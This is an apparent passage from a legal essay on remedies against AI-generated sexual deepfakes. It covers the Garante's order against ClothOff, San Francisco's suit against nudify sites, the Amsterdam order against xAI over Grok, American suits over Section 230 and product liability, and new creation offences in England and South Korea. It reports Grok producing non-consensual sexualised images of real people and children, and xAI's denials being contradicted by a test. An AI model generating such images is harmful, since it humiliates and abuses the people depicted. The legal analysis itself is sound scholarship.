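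Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*, report that on 1 October 2025 Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, issued an urgent order against AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., the British Virgin Islands company behind ClothOff, the nudify tool that featured in the New Jersey and Halifax cases. The Garante declared the company's processing of personal data unlawful and immediately restricted it for Italian users. ClothOff had no age restrictions, no system for checking consent and no notice that its pictures were made with AI, according to datenschutz notizen's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders an immediate stop to deepfake app*. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority imposed temporary restriction on processing* lists the company's breaches of the GDPR provisions on lawful and transparent processing, accountability,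 and building data protection into a product's design.

The Garante did not have to wait for a victim to identify the person who uploaded her picture, or prove that the company intended harm. But the company is in the Caribbean and may ignore the regulator. An order limited to Italian users also protects victims poorly, because the women in the pictures are usually not users. It may not stop a man in France from uploading a photograph of a woman in Milan.

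Both regulators applied rules that do not distinguish sexual fakes from other misuse of a face. In July 2026 the Garante used the same law against a broadcaster whose satirical programme showed AI-altered clips of the news director Enrico Mentana. PPC Land's *Mediaset faces 30-day deadline after Italy bans Mentana deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Garante banned further use of Mentana's data and issued a warning but no fine.

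The generality of the rules matters more in a criminal case. Chu was convicted of using personal data outside the necessary scope of a specific purpose, a description that might also fit a shop assistant who sells a customer list. The High Court judges wrote about human dignity and humiliation when explaining his sentence, but the name of the offence refers to neither. Spain's regulator has tried in its guidance to distinguish sexual images from other misuse of data. BABL AI's *Spain’s Data Protection Authority Warns of ‘Visible and Invisible’ Risks* reports that the agency promises closer scrutiny of sexual content and images of minors, and that it warns realistic fakes can do as much harm as authentic pictures, or more.

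### Making a fake without sharing it

The best argument for data protection law is that it covers making an image as well as sharing it. Most other existing laws apply only after the maker has threatened or contacted someone, or shown someone the picture. Under the GDPR, altering a woman's photograph counts as processing personal data, and the maker's motive does not excuse it. The GDPR therefore seems to cover a neighbour who makes fake sexual videos of a woman for his own entertainment.

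The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Taiwan has a similar exemption, according to a guide published by Mondaq. These exemptions are meant to spare people from having to justify their address books and family albums, but a neighbour who keeps synthetic intimate videos on his own computer can claim the same protection.

The EU's Court of Justice has limited the household exemption in two cases. In 2003 it held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish churchgoer who described fellow volunteers on a public website, because an indefinite number of people could read the page. In 2014 it held that courts must read the exemption narrowly and that it did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. A victim's lawyer could argue from the camera case that a man who takes a colleague's picture from the internet has also reached outside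 his household. The argument is reasonable but probably weaker than it sounds, since the camera kept recording people in a public place, while the man has only altered a picture that he keeps at home. In Hong Kong, the privacy regulator opened a criminal investigation in 2025 into a university student accused of making fakes of women he knew.

Sharing the picture with eight friends on WhatsApp falls between these cases. Eight people chosen by the sender are not an indefinite number, so he could plausibly claim the exemption. Chu could not have claimed it, because he was running a business. Anyone who posts a fake on a public site could not claim it either.

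According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to those who provide the tools for other people's household activities, so the exemption does not protect a company like ClothOff. It needs a legal ground for processing a woman's photograph even if the man who uploaded it does not. If he instead runs a downloaded model on his own computer, he does all the processing himself, and there is no such company to pursue.

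## Suing and ordering the companies behind the tools

A victim has to find each man who uploaded her photograph to ClothOff before she can sue him. If she sues the company behind the tool instead, she has only one defendant, and an order that stops the company also protects women whose pictures nobody has uploaded yet. But legislators wrote most image laws for people who share pictures, so a company that only generates them can often argue that it has broken none of these laws.

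### What the toolmaker has done

A nudify site returns the finished picture only to the customer who ordered it. If he posts it, he, not the company, commits the act that an intimate-image offence punishes. The company's staff have never heard of the woman, so they can hardly intend to distress her, as the English offence required, and they can say they assumed she had agreed.

Prosecutors can charge people who help others commit crimes, but they normally have to show that the helper meant to assist. Civil courts are also cautious about holding helpers liable. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use its site, because Twitter had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had merely failed to stop it.

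A site that exists to undress women is in a weaker position than Twitter was. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, quotes an advertisement that invited men to skip the dates and "get her nudes". He also cites a survey of twenty nudify apps, seven of which marked their pictures and charged customers to remove the mark. Those facts make it hard for an operator to claim ignorance. The developer of a general-purpose image generator has a stronger defense, since most of its customers want other kinds of images and its terms usually forbid sexual fakes.

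Victims also struggle to establish which company to sue, because a fake nude seldom shows which site produced it. In the Harvard Gazette article *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws*, Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet said that false light and privacy claims are suited to suing the person who disseminated the image, but that it is unclear how to regulate the tool. She described possible rules ranging from holding only the user responsible, as American law mostly does with guns, to holding the toolmaker liable for every misuse, however hard it tried to prevent it. She thought the law could require toolmakers to make misuse difficult, but said that no American law then did.

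### San Francisco's case against the nudify sites

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites after two of his lawyers, both mothers of teenage daughters, sent him an article about girls targeted with such tools. He told Mantzarlis he was surprised that nobody had gone after the sites before (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

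According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024), the city accused the operators of breaking laws on deepfake, revenge and child pornography, as well as California's unfair competition law. The unfair competition law made the suit possible because it treats any unlawful business practice as unfair competition. A city attorney can therefore enforce another statute's prohibition, even a criminal one, in civil court. He can seek an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation without needing a victim to come forward.

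He does need to show that the business broke another law. For pictures of adults, the city could cite California's statute on sexual deepfakes, in force since 2020. The case is only partly a test of existing law, because it applies an old enforcement power to prohibitions, some of which were new.

Chiu's office did not know who owned many of the sites when it sued. Fortune (2024) reported that they were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, and that the tool used on the schoolgirls in Almendralejo was still online after a court sentenced the boys. One operator, Briver, settled in June 2025, accepting a permanent ban on running such sites and agreeing to pay $100,000 in civil penalties, according to MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025). Civil penalties go to the government, so the women in the pictures received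 none of the money.

By February 2026 the city had served eight defendants. Briver and Richard Tang had settled, and Chiu expected to win default judgments against at least three companies that had not responded. His staff were still trying to serve another defendant, Gaofan Xu. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California".

A site that blocks Californians can still sell a man in Nevada a fake nude of a woman in San Francisco. A default judgment is hard to collect from a company abroad, but it may be more useful for persuading the businesses a site depends on, such as web hosts and payment companies, to stop serving it. The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that internet intermediaries had already helped the city.

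The case has produced little law. Tang argued in 2025 that Section 230 protected him and that his tool was protected speech, according to Particle's *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*. He then settled, and defendants who default present no defense.

A private claimant faces the same problem serving the defendant, with fewer resources. In October 2025 a clinic at Yale Law School sued the company behind ClothOff on behalf of a New Jersey teenager and spent months trying to deliver the papers.

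### The Amsterdam order

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is much easier to find. On 29 December 2025 Musk announced that people could use its chatbot, Grok, to edit pictures posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over the next 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. X restricted the feature to paying users around 9 January and announced further blocks on 14 January.

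Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that works against online sexual abuse, wrote to the companies on 4 February, received no reply, and applied to a court on 19 February. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, reports that the foundation thought regulators were moving too slowly. The European Commission had opened an investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In December, as an EU ban on nudify tools took effect, Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, was still asking whether Europe needed more rules or had to enforce the ones it had.

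The Amsterdam District Court issued its *Interim Judgement* (2026) on 26 March, five weeks after the application. The defendants were xAI, X Corp. in the United States, and the Irish company that runs X in Europe. Offlimits sued in the public interest and asked for no damages, so it did not have to name any victims.

Offlimits based its two demands on different legal grounds. For fakes of real people it relied on the GDPR, because digitally undressing someone in a photograph without their consent is unlawful processing of personal data. That ground does not cover child abuse images of invented children, which may contain nobody's data. For those, it relied on the general Dutch law of wrongful acts, which covers conduct that breaches unwritten standards of proper behaviour. The judge accepted both grounds. She did not need to decide whether a fake counts as an image of a person, a question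 the criminal court had to decide in the Sijtsma case.

The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims and had already fixed the problem. On 6 March their lawyers wrote that they "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok could still make intimate fakes of real people. On 9 March, the day the two sides met, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, with no check on whether he had agreed. The companies also told the court that nobody could guarantee complete prevention, which contradicted their claim that abuse images of children were impossible to generate. They admitted that they had not tested prompts that specified a child's age, saying that the law forbids it.

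The companies' main defence was that the user generates the picture and Grok is only a tool. The judge replied that she could order a company to stop something without deciding whether it was liable. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it was the right party to prevent the images. The EU's Digital Services Act supports this approach. It protects hosts from liability for users' content they do not know about, but still lets courts order them to end an infringement.

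The order bans xAI from generating or distributing sexual imagery that undresses people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also bans xAI from producing or distributing child abuse material in the Netherlands, including pictures of invented children. Neither X company may offer Grok on the platform while Grok breaches these bans. Each of the three companies must pay €100,000 for every day it fails to comply, up to €10 million.

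The first ban applies according to where the person in the picture lives. xAI breaches it if a man in Texas uses its tool to undress a picture of a woman from Utrecht, but not if a man in Utrecht does the same to a woman from Texas. The Italian regulator's order against ClothOff depended instead on the user, because it applied to Italian users. The Dutch judge further narrowed the order against X Corp., which offers no service in the Netherlands, because she had no power over pictures of invented people distributed abroad.

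Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban works worldwide in practice because Grok does not verify where the person in a photograph lives, so xAI can comply only by turning the function off everywhere. The reasoning is sound, but a company willing to accept some risk could block only Dutch users and hope that few people elsewhere upload pictures of Dutch residents.

Tushnet observes that European regulators often give companies credit for genuine efforts to comply, but this judgment makes no such allowance, and undressing even one Dutch resident would breach it. Dutch courts can lift a penalty if compliance proves impossible, so the companies could argue that later. The cap on the penalty is a bigger weakness, because after 100 days of defiance the amount a defendant owes would stop growing, and Offlimits would have to return to court for a new penalty. As of early December 2026, there seem to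 be no reports of an appeal or of any company paying a penalty.

In England, the Labour MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court for a similar remedy, an order requiring permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

### Section 230 and pictures a company's own model makes

American claimants face an obstacle that Offlimits did not. Section 230 of the Communications Act, added in 1996, provides that an online service shall not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on them. Zeran received death threats and complained repeatedly to AOL. The appeals court held that AOL was not liable even if it had known about the posts and left them up.

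Courts have applied the rule to orders as well as damages. In 2018 California's Supreme Court held that a trial judge could not order Yelp to remove reviews that the judge had found defamatory in a suit against their author. On that reading, the Dutch judge's distinction between an order and liability would not help an American claimant.

Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property. Appeals courts disagree about whether the intellectual property exception includes the right of publicity. The appeals court that covers California decided in 2007 that it does not. Another decided in 2021 that it does, in a case brought by a Pennsylvania newsreader whose picture had appeared in dating advertisements on Facebook. Louk thinks the Take It Down Act probably overrides Section 230 when the Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act's removal duties, but notes that platforms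 may still rely on Section 230 when victims sue them.

Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information provided by someone else. The statute defines the provider of information as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. The central question in the Grok cases is whether that definition covers a company whose model generates a nude image at a user's request.

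The best precedent for xAI is *Carafano v. Metrosplash* (2003). Someone posted a fake profile of an actress on a dating site, with sexual answers and her home address. The site supplied the questionnaire and the multiple-choice answers, but the court held that the profile was the user's content because he had chosen what to say. A Grok user similarly picks the woman and tells the software to undress her, and without him there would be no picture. xAI can add that every image editor helps its users create things, and that developers could not offer one if they were liable for each use.

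But the dating site only arranged what the user told it. When a person types "Remove her clothes", they supply a photograph and an idea, and the model generates the naked body. The words "in part" make it difficult to argue that the company contributed nothing. In 2008 the same appeals court held that a flatmate-matching site had partly developed discriminatory listings because it required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children. xAI contributes more to a generated nude than that site contributed to its listings.

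The purpose of the section supports the same conclusion. Congress did not want hosts to have to judge millions of posts written by strangers. xAI, however, decides what its own model will produce and can block a picture before anyone sees it. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, made this argument when she sued xAI in January 2026. According to The Verge (2026), her lawyers wrote that material Grok generates and publishes is "xAI's own creation".

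The claimants seem to me to have the stronger argument on the text, although no appeals court appears to have decided the point for a generated image. Even if they won, the section could still apply in some cases. If a stranger saves the picture and uploads it to Facebook, for example, Facebook is an ordinary host. X Corp. might also argue that Grok's pictures are information from another company, xAI, even though the two have the same owner.

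A company that gives up Section 230 protection by accepting that the pictures are its own may then claim First Amendment protection for them. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes this trade-off for platform features in general, but notes that a California judge's August 2026 order casts doubt on whether courts will accept it. xAI has already challenged Minnesota's new ban on nudify tools on constitutional grounds. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court suspended the ban in October.

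In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in August that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to grant it Section 230 protection. If xAI loses its Section 230 argument before a trial judge in California, it will normally have to hand over documents and perhaps face a jury before it can appeal. That puts pressure on xAI to settle, which would leave the Section 230 question open.

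### The American suits against xAI

On 2 January 2026 a South Carolina woman posted a picture of herself, fully clothed, on X. Hendrix (2026) reports that the next day she found Grok had publicly posted a version of the picture showing her in a revealing bikini. She sued xAI in a federal court in California on 23 January, on behalf of everyone in the same position. Three more people have joined the suit, including a man whose shirtless photograph Grok altered and a woman who alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor.

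Her lawyers call Grok "defective" and "unreasonably dangerous", according to *Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI*. These terms come from product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from badly designed goods. Because the claim is about how the company built the product, it may fall outside Section 230. In 2021 the appeals court that covers California let such a claim proceed against Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed, after three young men died in a car crash.

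A claimant alleging a design defect usually tries to show that a safer design was practical. That should be easy here, because Tushnet says the other big models did not allow this, and X added restrictions within weeks. American evidence rules limit the use of later repairs to prove a defect, but allow evidence of a repair if the company says it was not feasible. The type of injury is a harder problem. Courts developed product liability for accidents such as car crashes and exploding bottles, and many hesitate to award damages for distress without physical harm. Many also hesitate to treat software as a product.

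A negligence claim does not require the tool to be a product, but the claimant must persuade the court that xAI owed a duty to people who appear in photographs and that the user's wrongdoing does not break the causal link between xAI's carelessness and the harm. xAI launched an editing tool inside a social network full of strangers' pictures, so misuse was at least foreseeable.

St. Clair also sued for public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Governments have sued opioid makers on this ground with mixed results, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment in 2021. A private person must normally show an injury different in kind from everyone else's. St. Clair can probably do so, since the pictures are of her, but that makes it less clear which public right was interfered with.

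These claims all have the advantage of not depending on nudity. Section 6851, the federal right to sue over intimate images, probably does not cover a bikini picture, or some of the pictures in a suit that Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, filed on 18 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that users had Grok remove her hijab and write a racial slur on her forehead, and that when she reported the images, X hid them from her while everyone else could still see them.

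Three Tennessee teenagers brought a suit in March. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser (2026), says a man who has since been arrested turned real photographs of them into explicit images and videos. The claimant in another proposed class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, alleges that xAI used Grok's abusive output to train it further. If the claimant proves this, xAI will find it much harder to present itself as a neutral supplier.

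### Terms of service

Much of the dispute so far has been over where to sue. Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to courts in northern Texas. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI says three of the four claimants in the California case accepted the terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice. One of the three opened his account in 2009, when the terms did not mention future changes. The fourth claimant is not alleged to use X.

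The two courts have ruled differently on whether to move the cases to Texas. The California judge let the claimants stay anonymous in July, and on 28 September he refused to pause the case or move it there, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. In New York, a judge refused St. Clair an emergency order in January and later sent her case to Texas. In July the judge refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to stop it, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

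xAI had argued that St. Clair accepted its terms when she asked Grok to take the pictures down. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, replied that she had had little choice, because the pictures would otherwise have stayed online, according to *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. A court that accepted xAI's argument would penalise victims for trying the quickest remedy first.

Companies can also enforce their terms of service against people who misuse their tools. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of generating child abuse material with Grok. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it the first such case. The suit fits xAI's position that the user is responsible, but to win, xAI must prove that Grok produced the material, which is also part of what the teenagers have to prove. In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong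 company behind the nudify app CrushAI for advertising on Facebook and Instagram in breach of Meta's rules. That kind of suit can cut a toolmaker off from customers, but it protects victims only as long as Meta finds suing worthwhile.

### Promises about safety

Virginia and Oregon brought the first state lawsuits over Grok's images on 23 November 2026, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX is a defendant because Musk merged xAI into it in February. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

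The claim about misleading statements is the more conventional one. xAI's policy prohibited users from depicting people "in a pornographic manner", and Louk identifies the gap between that policy and what Grok produced as a main source of the trouble. A state can prove deception by comparing the two, without identifying who created any particular picture. But a nudify site that openly offers to undress women does not deceive its customers, so the law on misleading statements is most useful against companies that promised not to allow such images.

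Oregon's additional claim would not have this limit, but it is harder to win. Tushnet points out that unfairness usually means unfairness to people as consumers, and a woman in a photograph may have bought nothing. The claimants who posted their own pictures on X at least used the service, but the man in Offlimits' test video may not have.

### Results by December 2026

| Case | Main legal basis | Result | Money |
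| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco, nudify sites | Unfair competition law | 11 sites closed, at least in California; two settlements | $100,000 from Briver, to the government |
| Offlimits, Amsterdam | GDPR and Dutch law of wrongful acts | Ban on undressing Dutch residents | Penalties of up to €10 million per company; none reported |
| St. Clair, New York | Public nuisance and unsafe design | Emergency order refused; transfer to Texas | None |
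| Class action, California | Product liability | Case stays in California; claimants anonymous | None |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection | Filed in November 2026 | None |

The Dutch court took five weeks to order xAI to stop. The California class action had been running for eight months when the judge decided where it would be heard. The American claimants want damages, which take longer to decide, but St. Clair also asked for an urgent order and did not get one.

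San Francisco's total includes only the sites that the city originally pursued, so it would miss any operator that had reopened under another name, which costs little to do. One of the sites in the case was called Deepnude, the name of an app that its developers had withdrawn in 2019 after a public outcry. Briver's settlement forbids it to run any similar site, which is more useful than closing one address, but a new owner could start again with the same software.

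That software often comes from open models, which anyone can download and retrain. San Francisco says in its complaint, quoted by KQED, that earlier versions of these models still circulate after their developers add safeguards to new ones. xAI can change Grok for every user at once, but the developer of an open model cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. An injunction against that developer would do little about those copies, although a claim for damages could still succeed.

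The Tennessee teenagers' case may test that. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), it now also names Stability AI, which is associated with the open image generator Stable Diffusion. Louk writes that the training data for a 2022 version of that model inadvertently included child abuse images. Stability AI will presumably argue that it released a general-purpose model, which other people adapted for abuse. The claimants will have to show that it should have foreseen this before publishing a model it could not take back.

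## What no existing law covered, and what dedicated statutes added

A lawsuit against a toolmaker imposes no liability on the customer, and a customer who made synthetic intimate images but kept them private had usually broken no criminal law. Victims in Hong Kong, Minnesota and Toronto learned of this gap after someone else found the images.

### Fakes that nobody shared

In February 2025 the girlfriend of a law student at the University of Hong Kong saw sexual images he had made of women he knew, and told their classmates. Yu (2025), in *Hong Kong Law Students Pursue Justice Against AI Deepfakes*, reports that the student had more than 700 files, including the original photographs, in folders named after the women. Yu puts the number of women at 20 or more, while Wu (2025), in *It’s my face, but it’s not me*, puts it at nearly 30. The women included friends, classmates and former teachers.

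The university's disciplinary committee decided that this was not an offence it could deal with, so the university sent him a warning letter. He apologised and gave up a year abroad, but some of the victims had to share classrooms with him for weeks. In September the Equal Opportunities Commission, which handles sexual harassment complaints, told the women that their case did not meet the legal definition. The privacy commissioner opened a criminal investigation but saw "no immediate need" to amend the privacy law.

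Hong Kong punished people who published fake intimate images, but Eric Chan, a solicitor familiar with the case, told Yu that uploading a photograph to an AI platform probably does not count as publishing it. Prosecutors once used a broader offence, obtaining access to a computer with dishonest intent, for many kinds of misconduct on phones and laptops. In 2019 Hong Kong's highest court held that the offence does not cover a person's use of their own computer. The privacy commissioner faces a similar difficulty because the main offences in the privacy ordinance concern disclosing data.

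In 2024, women around Minneapolis learned that a man they knew had used a face-swapping site to make sexual images from the Facebook pictures of about 80 women. Minnesota had made sharing such images a crime in 2023, but nobody could show that he had shared any, and laws on child sexual abuse material did not apply because the women were adults. Several of them went on to campaign for a law against the tools themselves.

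Toronto police also brought no charge, although the victims were teenage girls. Other teenagers had found the pictures on a boy's phone at a sleepover and filmed them as evidence. In the column *Police are wrong*, Canadian lawyer Sayers (2025) reports that an officer who visited the boy's home said the phone had been wiped, and that police used slides to explain to the girls why they could do nothing. Police apparently thought the case depended on whether the boy had shared the pictures.

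Sayers argues that Canada needed no new law because the Criminal Code already offered several charges. Most of her suggestions are weak. Inciting hatred normally requires a public statement, and the boy had made none. Mischief in relation to computer data covers interfering with someone's use of their data, but the boy had copied pictures that the girls could still use. Her strongest suggestion is the child pornography offence, because in Canada it covers making and possessing images as well as sharing them.

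The most likely obstacle to that charge is the exception in *R v Sharpe* for material that a person creates alone and keeps for private use. The Supreme Court had in mind things like diaries and drawings. A boy who uploads a classmate's photograph to a company's software probably does not create the result alone, and a realistic nude of a real girl can injure her, unlike a drawing of an imaginary one. A prosecutor could have asked a judge to decide whether the exception applied. Sayers is also persuasive about the investigation, since police often recover data from wiped phones and can ask a court to order app companies to hand over records.

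Such gaps were common. *Legal loopholes don't help victims of sexualised deepfakes abuse*, a 2024 Monash Lens article by academics, found that Victoria was the only Australian state whose law specifically covered making a sexual deepfake of an adult. In the United States, it identified only Hawaii, Louisiana and Texas as having such laws.

### Making and requesting in England, making and watching in South Korea

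Since 6 February 2026, conduct like the Hong Kong student's has been a crime in England. *New Law Criminalises Deepfake Creation* (Peters, 2026), a defence solicitor's guide, notes that the offence covers images made with conventional photo editing as well as AI. It carries a potentially unlimited fine. If the maker later shares the picture, prosecutors can add a second charge.

The English offence of requesting an image covers people who get someone else to make it. If a man pays a stranger to make a fake of his former partner, both can be guilty. Alex Woolf, who asked Reddit users to put women's faces on pornographic performers, would now commit an offence by asking. In South Korea, a student who commissioned 17 composites in 2017 escaped conviction because the Supreme Court held that computer files were not "objects". The English offence applies whatever form the image takes.

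When Peters wrote, three days after the law took effect, no one had been prosecuted for creation alone. Such cases will probably remain rare, because police will usually have to rely on a partner, friend or repair technician to report the images, or find them while investigating something else.

South Korea's 2020 article covered people who made sexual fakes only if they did so in order to distribute them. A man with a folder of fakes could say that he had made them for himself, and prosecutors then needed messages, uploads or payments to contradict him. The law therefore worked well against people who ran chat rooms but badly against someone like the Hong Kong student.

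In 2024 reporters exposed Telegram channels that held fakes of students, teachers and soldiers. Yu reports that the fakes affected as many as 500 schools and that one channel had nearly 220,000 members. That autumn the legislature removed the purpose requirement and raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing such images from five years to seven. It also made possessing or viewing them a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, about $21,740. A committee had limited the possession offence to people who acted "knowingly", but the full assembly deleted the word after critics warned that buyers would plead ignorance. The deletion may matter less than the critics hoped, because Korean criminal law requires intent for most offences.

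### Arguments over private fakes

England acted against the advice of its Law Commission, which had recommended in 2022 that making an intimate image of someone without their consent should not in itself be a crime. *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) (2025)*, a law article written before Parliament's new offences took effect, takes the opposite view. It argues that a woman loses control over her sexual image when someone makes a fake of her, whether or not he shares it, and that she has no remedy until he does. It also argues that tolerating creation feeds the market for distribution.

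The better argument for a creation offence is that victims can find out even if the maker tells nobody. The argument about the market is weaker, since a man who keeps his pictures supplies nobody. In Hong Kong, Minnesota and Toronto, the women and girls all found out, although none of the makers had chosen to tell them. Anyone who borrows, steals or repairs a device can see files that its owner regards as private. The woman bears most of the consequences of this risk, which the maker created. With a creation offence, prosecutors also do not have to prove what a suspect sent, and to whom, from a phone he has since wiped.

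The article's proposed remedy, strict liability, goes too far because prosecutors would not have to prove anything about the defendant's state of mind. A man whose partner had plainly seemed to agree to a fake could then be convicted if she had not. Parliament instead excused anyone who reasonably believed that the woman consented, a defence that would rarely help a stranger who never asked her.

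Opponents can fairly ask how a generated nude differs from a drawing or a fantasy, neither of which is a crime. Stuart Hargreaves, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told Yu that creating sexually explicit imagery is not generally criminal and that artistic creation differs from voyeurism. He wants detailed reform and opposes quick amendments. The English offence answers part of this objection by covering only pictures that appear to be photographs or films, which excludes paintings and cartoons. This limit makes sense because a viewer may mistake a realistic fake for evidence of something the woman did.

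Doris Chong, who directs RainLily, a Hong Kong centre for victims of sexual violence, told Wu that the law should go much further and require consent before anyone uses another person's image, whatever the purpose. A rule that broad would also cover satire, news and much ordinary photography.

The privacy objection is about how police would enforce such a law. To prove that a man made a picture he never shared, they must search his devices, and many suspects will be teenagers. A survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales by the consultancy Crest Advisory, cited by Wu, found that one in four saw nothing wrong with making or sharing sexual deepfakes, or were neutral about it. Supporters can read that figure as a reason for a law that changes attitudes, but it also suggests that strict enforcement would make criminals of many people who have not thought about the issue. These worries apply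 more strongly to South Korea's viewing offence, since someone can open a file in a chat without having decided to harm anybody, while making a nude of a classmate is deliberate.

In the United States, a law against creating synthetic intimate images would also have to survive the First Amendment. The rulings in *Stanley* and *Zidel* both favour someone who keeps his pictures at home, although a fake of a real woman gives the government a stronger reason to act than ordinary obscenity does. Congress avoided the problem by leaving creation out of the Take It Down Act. Minnesota tried to avoid it by banning the tools. Masnick (2026), who writes the technology blog Techdirt, thinks nudify apps deserve social shunning but calls the Minnesota law very badly drafted and ridiculously overbroad. The federal appeals court that suspended the law in October has not yet issued a final ruling.

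Canada's reform, Bill C-16, also covers only people who distribute synthetic intimate images or threaten to, so a Canadian who made 700 files of adult classmates and kept them private would still not commit the new offence.

### Sharing for fun

Most older offences did not cover a man who nudifies a colleague's beach photograph and posts the result once to eight friends, but a dedicated English offence has done so since 31 January 2024. Under the basic offence in section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, prosecutors must prove that he intentionally shared a picture that shows, or appears to show, her in an intimate state, that she did not consent, and that he did not reasonably believe she had. If he shared it only for a laugh, he faces this basic offence, which magistrates try and which carries a maximum of six months in prison. Only the two aggravated offences, which carry up to two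 years, require proof of motive, although *The Weaponisation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* criticises the newer law for still requiring it. One applies if he meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, and the other if he shared the picture for his own or someone else's sexual gratification. Under the 2015 law, he could defend himself by saying he had posted the picture because he found it arousing, but that explanation now exposes him to a longer sentence.

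The Canadian offence has never required a motive, so the same conduct became a crime there too once Bill C-16 replaced the definition. Department of Justice Canada's *Changes to sentences in Bill C-16* (2026) shows that Parliament also raised the maximum sentence for sharing from five years to ten.

The American position is less clear. The Take It Down Act requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly published the fake without the person's consent, that the subject was not a matter of public concern, and that he either intended harm or caused it. Harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. A man who did not mean to hurt his colleague can therefore be guilty if she is harmed. If she never learns of the picture, prosecutors would have to show that it damaged her reputation among eight people who probably knew it was fake. They would also have to persuade a court that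 he had "published" it.

### Underwear and bikinis

Much of what Grok produced in January 2026 showed women in bikinis, underwear or transparent clothes, as users had requested. These images were not nude, but they could humiliate the women about as much as nude images could.

English law covers many of these edits. Its definition of an intimate state includes breasts, buttocks or genitals that are covered only by underwear, or visible through wet or transparent clothing. In 2025 an Ontario judge found a picture of a wife in a bra insufficiently nude, but it would probably meet the English definition. A bikini is a harder case because it covers about as much as underwear but people wear it in public. If an edit replaced a woman's office clothes with a string bikini, a prosecutor could argue that she is effectively shown in underwear, while a defence lawyer could argue that a bikini is ordinary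 beachwear.

The Take It Down Act takes its definition of an intimate depiction from the 2022 federal law that created a right to sue. That definition requires uncovered nudity or sexually explicit conduct. A picture edited to put someone in a bikini shows neither, and one edited to put them in underwear would qualify only if the pose were explicit. The Act would therefore not help the South Carolina woman who sued xAI over a bikini picture.

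### Threats with no demand

Older extortion law did not cover a man who threatened to post a fake only to frighten someone. The English threat offence, in force since January 2024, requires only that he intended her to fear he would do it, or was reckless about that. Canada's new offence also requires no demand. It carries up to ten years in prison, while Justice Canada notes that extortion still carries life and that sextortion is now an aggravating factor in sentencing for extortion. The Take It Down Act covers threats made to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress.

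Bill C-16 also changed the older offence of criminal harassment. Canadian prosecutors previously had to prove that the victim feared for her safety, which often meant calling her to testify. They now have to prove that a reasonable person in her circumstances would have been afraid. This could help in cases like the one in Halifax, where the defendant was convicted of harassment but not of the intimate-image charge. The harassment offence still does not cover a fake that degrades a woman without giving her reason to fear for her safety.

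### Removal within 48 hours

Chong told Wu that most victims who come to RainLily care more about stopping the pictures from spreading than about filing a police report. Hong Kong courts can order removal, but many victims do not know this or cannot bear to wait. Existing American law helped even less, because Section 230 protected the sites and a defamation suit could take years.

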